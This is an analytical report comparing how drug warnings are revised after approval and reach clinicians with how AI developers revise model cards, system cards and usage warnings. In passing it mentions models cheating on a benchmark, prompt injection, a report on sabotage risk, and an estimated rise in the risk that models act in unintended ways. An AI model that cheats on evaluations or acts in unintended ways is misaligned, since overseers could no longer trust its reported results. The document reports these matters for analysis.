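# Do updated warnings about deployed AI systems change how people use them?

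## Drug labels, model cards and what a warning has to do

Companies that build AI systems publish documents describing what each system is for, how it did in testing and where it tends to fail, and they often put short cautions on the screen. They revise this material after release when they find a new problem or change the system. Little is known about whether people then use the system differently.

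For decades, regulators have added warnings to drugs that people already take, and researchers have studied whether doctors then changed what they prescribed, with mixed results. These studies are the best available guide to how people might respond to a revised AI warning, though how well they apply depends on how similar the two kinds of warning are.

### How a new risk reaches a drug label

A drug goes on sale before all its effects are known. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approve drugs based on clinical trials, which are small compared with the population that will later take them. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines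 and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a one-in-six chance of appearing at all among 1,787 people, and a single case might well be attributed to chance.

Trials also tend to be short and to enroll similar participants. According to *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications*, they disproportionately leave out children, the elderly, women of reproductive age and patients with other illnesses. The paper's example is rofecoxib, which the FDA approved in 1999 and which quickly became a bestseller. Larger trials later showed that it raised cardiovascular risk, and its maker withdrew it.

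The FDA continues to monitor drugs after approving them. According to its *Drug Safety Communications*, agency staff review later trials, case reports and the medical literature, and may then require a change to the label. The label is a drug's official prescribing information, a long technical document written for the people who prescribe and dispense it.

The FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) describes how the agency can force a change to a drug's label. The agency writes to the company that holds the drug's approval, describes the serious risk and proposes new wording. The company has 30 days to submit a revised label or argue that no change is warranted. If they disagree, they normally have up to 30 days to discuss it, after which the FDA can order the change. A company that defies an order risks fines of up to $250,000 per violation and seizure of the product. If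 every stage takes the maximum time and there is no extension or appeal, the new label appears on the company's website about 115 days after the first letter.

The most serious warnings go in a box at the top of a drug's label, so they are commonly called "black box warnings". The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the box to have bold type and a heading with the word "WARNING" in capitals. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) ordinarily reserves the boxed warning for a few situations. A reaction may be so serious that a prescriber has to weigh it against the drug's benefit, or careful use may prevent a serious reaction or make it milder. The FDA may also have approved the drug only with restrictions on its distribution or use, such as those under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS).

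Boxed warnings date from 1979, and Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, found them on 626 drugs. Not all of these are revisions, because a drug may need a box from the day of its approval, according to *Boxed Warnings and Other FDA Communication Tools*, a guide for physicians. In that case, researchers cannot compare how the drug was used before and after the warning.

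Regulations require a drug's label to list "recent major changes", but the list helps only doctors who open the label. To reach others, the FDA can issue a safety communication, which tells clinicians or the public about a new drug risk. Health care providers may also get letters, usually from the manufacturer. The FDA's *Dear Health Care Provider Letters* (2014) covers three types: one for serious hazards, one for other important changes to the prescribing information, and one that corrects misleading advertising. The agency wants these letters to be no longer than two pages and to begin with what is new and what, if anything, the reader should do about it.

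Label revisions can add or remove warnings. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from a group of drugs for diabetes and weight loss. In September it added a boxed warning about low phosphate levels to the label of Injectafer, an iron injection.

### The documents around an AI system

AI has no exact equivalent of the label. Several kinds of text do parts of its job.

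The oldest is the model card, a document that describes an AI model's intended uses, test results and limitations. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed releasing a one- or two-page card with any trained model. They took the idea of listing unsuitable uses from warning labels on food and toys. A card might rule out using the model on very short texts or colour photographs.

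A system card is a longer safety report that an AI developer publishes with a major model or product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains evaluations from before deployment. The terms "model card" and "system card" overlap in practice, since Anthropic's developer documentation lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes both kinds, along with dated addenda, on its *Deployment safety* web page.

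The developer also writes a usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with its models. Anthropic keeps its policy among the terms on its website, and the model summaries in its transparency hub link to it under "Acceptable Uses" (Anthropic, 2026).

The last kind is the usage warning, which the user of an AI product sees on the screen or in the output itself. The assistant on Anthropic's *发布说明*, the Chinese edition of its release notes, has a typical one: "Responses are generated using AI and may contain mistakes." The product's operator writes this text and is often a different company from the one that trained the model.

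The parallel with drugs is weak in two respects. A drug regulator can dictate the wording of a warning and set a deadline for it, whereas an AI developer mostly decides for itself what to write and when to revise it. The European Union's AI Act does impose documentation and monitoring duties, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that such frameworks often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining when a developer must disclose one.

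The other difference is that a drug stays the same while knowledge about it grows, whereas an AI product can change while keeping its name. Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into layers. A developer may alter the model itself, the system around it (standing instructions, safety filters, and the rules that route a question to one model or another), or the interface through which people use it. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that matters to users but that the developer does not disclose. After such an update, the published card may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

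An "update" to an AI document can mean several things. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduces a new model, GPT-5.2. A later OpenAI card covers the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but some OpenAI products still used the July versions, so readers need to know the month as well as the name. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a changelog that lists spelling corrections alongside a changed description of the company's safeguards.

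The closest equivalent to a drug label revision is an entry in Anthropic's transparency hub. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company raised its estimate of the risk that its models act in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity testing. This is the kind of new knowledge about risk that changes a drug label, but it is hard to see what an ordinary customer should do about it.

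### From revision to behaviour

Suppose a developer finds that its model misreads doses on scanned medical charts, and adds a paragraph about this to the system card. A hospital pharmacist uses the model every day through another company's software. Six things have to happen before the warning changes what she does.

1. The revision has to reach her. She has never opened a system card, so it reaches her only if the software company passes the news on.
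2. She has to notice it. If the company adds a sentence under the text box, in the same grey type as the old notice, she may look straight past it.
3. She has to understand it. "May contain mistakes" gives her no reason to think of scanned charts.
4. She has to believe it. If she has checked forty scans and found forty correct doses, she may put the warning down to the lawyers.
5. She has to be able to act. Perhaps the hospital has no other way to read the charts, or allows her no time to check them.
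6. She has to act. People forget, especially at the end of a shift.

If any of these steps fails, she handles Tuesday's charts as she handled Monday's. The chance that the revision changes what she does is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆, where each factor is the chance of getting through one step, given that she has got through the earlier ones. If each chance is 80%, the product is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If the news reaches one pharmacist in twenty, even a perfectly written warning changes what at most one in twenty do.

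In practice, clinicians also hear about drugs indirectly. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) lists journals, sales representatives, professional associations and continuing education as sources of drug information, alongside the FDA's own notices. The software company could also switch to a better model without announcing it, which would make the pharmacist's tool safer even if she had read nothing.

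Separating these steps also helps explain why a warning failed. If use does not change after a warning, that result alone does not show whether people never saw the warning, saw it but didn't believe it, or had no alternative. The FDA recommends that manufacturers check to what extent the intended readers received a letter and know what it said. This is worth doing but covers only the early steps, because a doctor can know what a letter said and still prescribe as before.

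### What counts as a change in use

A person who acts on a warning about a drug or an AI system can stop using it, decide not to start, keep using it but avoid a particular use, or continue every use with an added check.

The actions that the FDA suggests for its letters fit this scheme fairly well: discontinue the drug, limit it to certain patients, reduce the dose, monitor the patient, or run a test before prescribing. Reducing the dose fits least neatly, but it makes most sense as avoiding a particular use, at the high dose. The FDA's safety communications include real cases. In February 2020 the agency asked the maker of the weight-loss drug Belviq to withdraw it, so patients had to stop taking it. In October 2020 it recommended avoiding a particular use of a common class of anti-inflammatory painkillers, from the twentieth week of pregnancy. In August 2025 it announced that it would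 recommend a check, in the form of additional, earlier brain scans for patients on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi.

The pharmacist has the same options. She could stop using the software, and another hospital that heard the news could decide not to buy it. She could also read scanned charts herself and use the model for the rest, or use the model for everything and check each dose against the original.

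What counts as success depends on which of these a warning aims at. A count of prescriptions or active users can fall because people stop or because they never start. It will probably miss the pharmacist who now compares every dose, even though she is doing what the developer hoped.

### Who reads an AI warning

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for seven groups of readers, from machine-learning practitioners to the people a model's outputs affect. Four kinds of reader matter most for a warning: developers who build products on someone else's model, organisations that deploy those products, professionals who use them at work, and the public.

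Developers write their cards mainly for other developers. Google's *Model Cards* calls today's cards "technical artifacts designed for developers", though it adds that regulators, companies and end users can find useful insights in them. Google also expects developers to design around a model's weaknesses or tell end users about them. The public therefore depends on developers who may do neither. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports that some critics worry the format may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people the models affect.

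Most drug studies follow prescribing clinicians, so it matters which of the four most resembles one. Professionals such as lawyers and accountants, like clinicians, use trained judgment in each case and are responsible for the result. But they often did not choose the AI tool, cannot switch to another and have never seen its system card.

Developers who build on a model are the better match for doctors. Like doctors, they choose a product on behalf of other people, have technical documentation addressed to them, can usually pick an alternative, and can make any of the four changes. An organisation that deploys AI is more like the hospital committee that decides which drugs to stock. A member of the public using a chatbot is closest to someone buying medicine off the shelf, without a prescriber. The FDA's power to require a safety change to a label, under the procedure described above, does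 not extend to nonprescription drugs.

Developers may decide less often than doctors, which affects anything a researcher might count. A doctor makes a new decision for each patient, so a drug warning has many chances to work, and prescribing can fall gradually over months. A developer may choose a model once and use it for every customer. If a revised warning reaches that developer, thousands of people may get a safer product overnight. Otherwise, none of them will unless the warning reaches them some other way.

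## How often a warning needs revising after release

A developer that plans to revise its warnings needs some idea of how often it will have to. Many studies have measured how often drugs receive new warnings after release, and their results range from one drug in ten to nearly every drug. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the studies counted.

### Later warnings on drugs

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels. They looked for safety withdrawals and boxed warnings added after release among the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. Forty-five drugs gained a boxed warning and 16 were withdrawn. Five did both, so 56 drugs (10.2%) had at least one of the two.

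That share understates the long-run risk, because a drug from 1998 had hardly any time to get a warning before the study ended. Lasser and colleagues therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each period, this method takes the drugs still under observation that have had neither a new boxed warning nor a withdrawal, and calculates the share that get through the period without either. It then multiplies the shares for all the periods together. By this estimate, a new drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

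In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications as events. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32.0%) had at least one event, and an estimated 30.8% had one within ten years of approval. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

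In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on a stand-in for real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must confirm the benefit later. By April 2025 the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of the 52 drugs (69.2%), and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

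### Why the rates differ

Most of the jump from 32% to 69% comes from a broader definition of a new warning, so it doesn't show that these cancer drugs were twice as likely to turn out dangerous. Mooghali and colleagues counted any new entry in the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label, which is much more common than a new boxed warning. Two other studies have a similar gap. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers medicines for rare diseases, and *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) covers cancer drugs at least ten years after approval.

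| Study | Drugs | Broadest count | New boxed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 | 69.2% (any safety action) | 11.5% |
| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | 214 | 69.2% (any safety change to the label) | 3.7% |
| Stefanovski and colleagues | 37 | 95% (any new warning or precaution) | 37.8% |

The two older studies differ for the same reason. Downing and colleagues found 123 events, but 59 of them were safety communications, which Lasser and colleagues did not count.

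The length of follow-up also affects the results. Lasser and colleagues found that half of all new boxed warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of a drug's launch. Lasser later helped extend the work to 748 drugs approved up to 2009, and The Hospitalist reported that half of the boxed warnings in this larger set appeared only after 12 years on the market. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the seven-year one includes withdrawals, which tend to come early. But a longer study also includes warnings issued after a shorter one would have ended.

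The evidence on speed of approval is mixed. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The FDA began to review drugs faster after a 1992 law, and two studies compared drugs from before and after it. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7 per 100 drugs from after the law received a new boxed warning or were withdrawn, against 21.2 from before, but it does not establish that the law was the cause. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found no significant difference in boxed warnings between the two periods.

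Drugs may need later warnings because the evidence at approval was thin, not because the review was quick. Developers release AI models based on tests that stand in for real use, so the models are more like cancer drugs given accelerated approval than ordinary drugs.

People also find more problems when they are required to look for them. Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required confirmatory studies had to include safety analyses had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 other drugs. A product without later warnings may be safe, or its problems may have gone unnoticed.

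Serious drug warnings often begin as milder ones. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender and colleagues, 2021) covers 83 antibody drugs with a combined 562 years on the market. Those drugs received 19 new boxed warnings, or 3.4 per 100 years on the market. For 14 of the 19, the label had already carried an ordinary warning about the risk, typically for more than three years. The other five, or 0.9 per 100 years, had no such earlier warning. An AI developer deciding which problems to watch could therefore start with the limitations already listed on its model card.

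### What developers change in published cards

Anthropic prints a dated changelog near the front of its recent system cards. The changelogs for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and the joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list 34 changes, dated from November 2025 to June 2026. Sorted by subject, with each main bullet point counted once, they look like this:

| Kind of change | Number | Example |
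|---|---|---|
| Editing, labels, links and credits | 18 | Repeated word removed |
| Test results and how tests worked | 12 | Score lowered from 53.1% to 53.0% |
| Company policy, safeguards or level of risk | 4 | "Low" risk corrected to "very low" |
| New warning about use | 0 | None |

Some entries could go in a different row. For example, one of the 18 edits adds links to a newly published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. None of them contains an instruction for customers to stop using a model, avoid a particular use or add a check because of a newly discovered danger.

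The corrections to test scores are small. The largest downward correction that gives both figures lowered Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent score on a web-search test from 74.72% to 74.01%, after Anthropic improved its methods for detecting when a model had cheated. A more substantial correction, to the Opus 4.5 card, concerns training data. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles from a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1, but it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The scores on the card came from a separate set that it had not used in training. A customer choosing between models might care about this correction but would not use Opus 4.5 any differently because of it.

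Two of the four entries on policy, safeguards and risk clarify Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card about its practice of not training on the model's written reasoning. In the Opus 4.6 card, it changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" to match the original wording of a promise.

The other two are in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 25, Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of the risk that its models act in unintended ways, because the summary disagreed with the body of the card. That edit corrected a mistake, whereas the August Risk Report's change from "very low" to "low" reflected new knowledge.

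The remaining entry reflects a change to the product rather than a newly found danger. In the first version of the card, Anthropic described limits on how well Fable 5 would help build the most advanced AI models and wrote that these limits would "not be visible to the user". Two days later it replaced them with a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model. An engineer could still act on this, for instance by choosing another model for that work.

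Developers also revise other safety documents. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. The clarification matters mainly to specialists, but it is closer to a safety revision than most entries in the six cards because it gave readers less reason for confidence than the first version had.

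OpenAI similarly revised a system card to keep up with a product. The company dated its GPT-5.5 card April 23, 2026, and updated it the next day with information about safeguards for the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, logged another revision to that page in September, but only the list of suggested articles at the foot of the page had changed. Automatic counts of revisions will include many like this.

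None of the six Anthropic changelogs has an entry dated more than about a month after the card came out, whereas the first serious event for a drug typically comes years after its release. Developers seem to use changelogs to correct a document soon after they publish it. What they learn from use is more likely to appear elsewhere, such as in a risk report or the next model's card.

### What the law requires

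The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, to keep their technical documentation up to date. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, from July 2025, must revise the documentation when the relevant facts change and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Regulators can ask for the documentation, and companies that build on the model are entitled to part of it. The code encourages developers to publish the information but does not require it.

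For the most powerful models, signatories must also send a report on large-scale risks to the European Commission's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think something has seriously weakened their case for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or a major change in how people use the model. For a company's most capable models, an update is normally due at least every six months. The public may get a summary, but only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

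California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be a system card, covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not expressly require a developer to revise its report when it learns something new about an unchanged model.

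If a model misreads doses on scanned medical charts, as in the earlier example, the software company that supplies the hospital could reasonably expect to be told under the EU rules, because the developer's documentation for such companies must explain the model's limitations. In California, the developer would have no clear duty to publish anything unless it substantially modified the model. No rule in either place requires the developer to tell the pharmacist.

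### From ten years to one

Drug rates offer a rough starting point for estimating the chance that a model in service for one year will need a serious revision. Downing and colleagues estimated that 30.8% of drugs had a safety event within ten years. If the risk is the same at every moment, the yearly rate λ satisfies

e^(−10λ) = 1 − 0.308 = 0.692

so λ = −ln(0.692) / 10 ≈ 0.037, or about 3.7% a year. The chance of at least one event in a single year is then 1 − e^(−0.037), which is just under 4%. The confidence interval around the ten-year figure, 25.1% to 37.5%, gives a yearly rate between 2.9% and 4.7%. Lasser and colleagues' 20% over 25 years works out at only 0.9% a year, partly because they counted fewer kinds of event.

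If AI models needed serious revisions to their warnings at the drug rate of 3.7% a year, six models in use for a year each would have about 0.2 such revisions in total. The lack of new warnings in Anthropic's six changelogs is therefore no evidence that AI models need fewer serious warnings than drugs do.

The calculation assumes constant risk, but the risk changes over time. In the Downing study, the middle half of the first events came between 2.5 and 6.0 years after approval. Every drug in the study had at least six years of follow-up, so these figures imply rough rates of 3.3% a year for the first two and a half years, 5.5% a year until year six, and 2% a year after that. A model that followed the same pattern would face a slightly lower risk in its first year than the average suggests. Drugs with thinner evidence may have their first event sooner, as the 2.2-year median for the accelerated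 cancer drugs suggests, although that figure includes milder warnings.

A second assumption is that a year of AI use reveals as much as a year of drug use. Problems come to light as people use a product, and Begosh and colleagues found that drugs with more early prescriptions were more likely to receive a boxed warning. Use of an AI product can grow much faster than use of a drug. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses and people use it a million times a day, it will fail that way about 100 times on the first day. If one year of AI use revealed as much as five years of drug use, the chance of a serious revision within that year would be 1 − 0.692^0.5, or about 17%. If it revealed as much as ten years, the chance would be the full 30.8%.

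The right multiplier is unknown and probably differs between kinds of harm. Having more users does not speed up harms that take years to develop in each person, such as losing a skill through lack of practice. Someone also has to notice and report a failure. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of adverse drug reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system, and AI users cannot report wrong answers they never notice.

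Developers replace their models quickly, so they can report a new finding in the next model's system card instead of revising the current one. Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 between November 2025 and May 2026. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, although Anthropic's safeguards closed the gap in practice. Customers moving from Opus 4.7 had a new weakness to consider, but a count of revisions to existing cards would miss it.

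A developer can also fix a problem instead of warning about it, or change a model without telling anyone. In testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had gotten worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions for its own Claude app. A company that builds a chatbot on either model writes its own instructions, so it might still need a warning about the problem.

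Drug warnings can be slow and uneven, even though the FDA can order label changes. Lasser and colleagues found that the same boxed warning, about the danger of stopping a heart drug abruptly, appeared on timolol in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while three related drugs had no such box.

For AI, the number of revisions depends on how many problems developers find and how many they choose to disclose. If developers found a serious problem in 10% of models each year and revised the card for a third of those models, the published rate would be about 3.3%. That is close to the 3.7% rate for drugs, but the rate of serious problems would be nearly three times the drug rate. The drug rate is therefore a poor forecast of how often a card will change, and for a heavily used model it probably underestimates how often a new warning is needed.

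## Getting the revision to the people who can act on it

A developer with a new warning can edit the system card and leave people to find the change, or it can notify people directly, for instance by emailing customers. Drug companies and regulators do both, and surveys give some idea of how many clinicians each method reaches.

### How clinicians hear about drug warnings

European manufacturers, like American ones, send health professionals letters about serious new drug risks, typically at the regulator's request. *Healthcare Professionals' Self-Reported Experiences and Preferences Related to Direct Healthcare Professional Communications* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of Dutch doctors and pharmacists about these letters, covering four risks announced in the previous two years. Of the 3,488 people sent questionnaires, 1,141 replied. Among those who replied,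 88% said they knew that clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, interacts with some drugs for stomach acid. Only 56% said they knew that the painkiller etoricoxib can raise blood pressure, and among internists 40% did.

These figures are probably too high, because two-thirds of the people asked did not reply and those who did only had to tick "yes". 59% named professional journals as a source, 49% named the letters and 5% named the regulator's website. Nearly two-thirds had never used the website to look up a safety issue. A system card is also a page on a website, so a developer that only edits its card is relying on a route that few of these clinicians used.

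Even people who use a product regularly miss letters about it. Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, can cause malformations and developmental problems in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy, and the European regulator strengthened the warnings in 2014. Two years later, Toussi, Bardoulat and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*, surveyed 1,153 doctors in five countries who had prescribed the drug in the past year. Of these doctors, 57.9% knew of the letter, but 40.2% remembered neither the letter nor the educational material sent with it. Doctors who remembered both did better on all five of the main questions about safe prescribing. The mailing may not be the reason, since conscientious doctors may be more likely both to know the rules and to remember what they are sent.

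Awareness can be much lower. In the Malaysian survey in *Enhancing medication risk communication in developing countries*, only 20.7% of doctors and pharmacists were aware of such letters. The Saudi health professionals in *Assessment of Knowledge Regarding Safety Profile, Use, and Boxed Warnings of Fluoroquinolones* recognised an average of 2.3 of the FDA's eight boxed warnings on a common class of antibiotics, and 62.1% did not know that the latest dated from 2018. Saudi clinicians have less reason than American ones to follow the FDA, but professionals can also miss a symbol on their own country's documents. Newly monitored medicines in Finland carry a black triangle in their product information, and 26% of the professionals in *Regulation Awareness and Experience of Additional Monitoring among Healthcare Professionals in Finland* had never noticed it.

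Who sends a warning matters as well as how it is sent. On a five-point scale, the Dutch respondents rated information from the regulator 4.13 for trustworthiness and information from the drug industry 2.70. They preferred to get warnings from the regulator, the national centre for side-effect reports or their own professional associations. In May 2019 the Danish Medicines Agency began sending manufacturers' warning letters itself, partly so that doctors would not mistake them for advertising.

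A Dutch trial, *The Additional Value of an E-Mail to Inform Healthcare Professionals*, randomly divided 215 eye doctors and hospital pharmacists into two groups. Both groups got the usual letter about pegaptanib, an injection into the eye, and one also got an email from the regulator. Two weeks later, 81% of respondents in the email group knew that the injections can seriously raise the pressure inside the eye, compared with 47% in the other group. Nine people in the email group and nobody in the other group said they had acted on the warning.

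Only 40 people answered, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. About a fifth of each group replied, though, so the difference is less likely to come from who chose to answer. The trial cannot separate the effect of a second message from that of a more trusted sender.

After a warning arrives, someone still has to pass it on. Ryan, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, surveyed 277 family doctors and 219 community pharmacists in Ireland about these warning letters. Most relied on the letters as their main source of important safety news, although a few doctors also mentioned radio and television. In 44% of the doctors' answers, the practice put photocopies in staff post trays, and in only 9% did staff discuss the letter at a meeting. Among people who had received and acted on letters, 17% of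 the doctors and 42% of the pharmacists had acted on every one. Some letters will not have applied to any of their patients, so 100% would be an unrealistic benchmark.

A third of the doctors blamed a lack of time, and 10% said it was unclear who was responsible for acting. With valproate, a specialist starts the treatment and the family doctor renews the prescription, and some doctors did not know which of them had to make sure the patient gave informed consent. AI products have the same problem when one company trains the model, another builds the software and a hospital buys it. About nine in ten Irish respondents wanted an alert in the patient's electronic record at the moment of prescribing. Only 6% to 8% of those invited took part, so these answers probably come from the more attentive members of both professions.

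### Who reads a model card

AI developers announce changes by editing web pages, publishing changelogs and release notes, and sending emails. Nobody seems to have surveyed customers about which of these they see, though the Dutch researchers did a similar survey for drug letters. One experiment added model cards and then counted downloads, but download counts show little about who read the cards or when.

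The nearest evidence comes from a dispute over American health-records software. Companies that supply predictive tools with certified software must describe each tool's intended use, target patients, known risks and training data in what officials call a model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a federal proposal to drop this requirement. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That could be because clinicians never open the cards or because nobody has studied what happens when they do.

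### When a name points to a different model

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about matters such as versions, changelogs and safety tests. On average the companies earned 44.4% of the possible points, with totals from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Eight keep a changelog, where a customer might look for new warnings, but the entries mostly cover launches and prices. Three or four companies (the paper gives both numbers) record changes in how an existing version behaves, and two flag changes that affect safety. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. They counted only what an outsider can see, so they would have missed any changes that a company announced only by email to its customers.

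A warning about a particular version works only if readers know which version they are using. Customers can often request a model by a precise name, which refers to one fixed version, or by a general name, which the developer points to newer versions from time to time. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of which versions their general names currently refer to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the general name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

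Suppose the developer warns that the March version of its model misreads doses on scanned charts and the June version does not. The pharmacist's software company requests the model by its general name, which can refer to different versions over time. If the name still refers to the March version but the company assumes it has switched, the pharmacist keeps trusting doses she should check. If the name switched to the June version weeks ago without the company noticing, she checks every dose unnecessarily and may take the next warning less seriously. Once the name switches to a September version, the warning no longer covers the version she uses, even if the fault has returned.

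Members of the public have even less information. Seven of the nine companies run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which exact version its chatbot uses.

A precise name solves most of the problem, but customers have to trust that it is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies lets an outsider confirm that the model answering requests is the one in the published safety tests. Companies could choose to remove part of this obstacle. Replicate, which runs other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code that it computes from the contents, so a customer who notes the code can check later that nothing has changed. A software company could also run its own tests on the model, for example on fifty charts with known doses. However, six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking, though most of those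 terms are aimed at competitors.

A developer that emailed only its direct customers about a fault in an old model would miss everyone who gets it from a host such as Replicate, one of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall scored separately. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until September 10. A host's version can also differ from the developer's. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filtering by default that OpenAI's API does not have.

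### Changes that the summary leaves out

People who get a notice usually rely on the developer's own account of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how complete these accounts are for safety frameworks, which set out how developers will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu excluded model cards and system cards, so the results are only indirect evidence about those documents.

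Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and recorded each material change, meaning one that altered the substance of a commitment, for example by narrowing its scope or making it optional. Developers provided accounts of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader couldn't learn from the account both what had changed and in which direction. For 30% of all 392, the account mentioned neither the commitment nor its general area.

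Accounts were less complete when the developer had loosened a commitment. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were not fully identified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For instance, OpenAI's early framework committed the company to keep enabling external research and government access. The second version keeps only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and its twelve-item changelog omits the change.

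A Claude model did the first round of classification and Zhu settled the disputes, but no second person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models applied the same rules, which Zhu wrote, to a sample of fifty commitments. Their strict figures for that sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the result does not depend much on which model classifies the changes.

Deleting a known limitation from a model card or relaxing a restriction would be the equivalent of a weakening, and a summary could easily omit either. California requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, but as Zhu points out, a justification gives the reasons for a change without listing what changed.

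A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, works better than a written summary. For one Anthropic revision, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. The redline still gave no direction for two of the five, and a single important edit would be hard to spot in a system card full of spelling corrections. An issuer can avoid both problems by giving each material change its own line, with the old wording, the new wording and what the reader should now do differently.

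### Warnings and copied models

Some models reach people who aren't on any customer list. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other people can download and adapt it. They often do this by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, and the family spanned five generations.

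About 67% of the 1.86 million models had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. Cards tended to get shorter from one generation to the next, and more of them consisted of templates or automatically generated text. Laufer and colleagues measured the cards' length and form but did not check whether particular warnings survived. Makers of copies sometimes replaced the original's licence terms with more permissive ones, and people who do that may well also drop a paragraph about scanned charts.

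The losses compound with each generation of models. In a family of five generations, a warning on the original model's card must be copied four times to reach the last generation. If each maker copied it half the time, about 6% (0.5⁴) of the fifth-generation models would carry it. A warning that the developer adds later is even less likely to reach them, because the makers have already written their cards and have no particular reason to check the original's again.

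Hugging Face stores tags that link fine-tuned models to their parent models. The original developer could use these tags to find and warn the makers of fine-tuned versions, but would miss untagged models and anyone who downloaded a copy for private use. Fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse, so the makers would need to test for it before repeating the warning.

### Numbering the hazards

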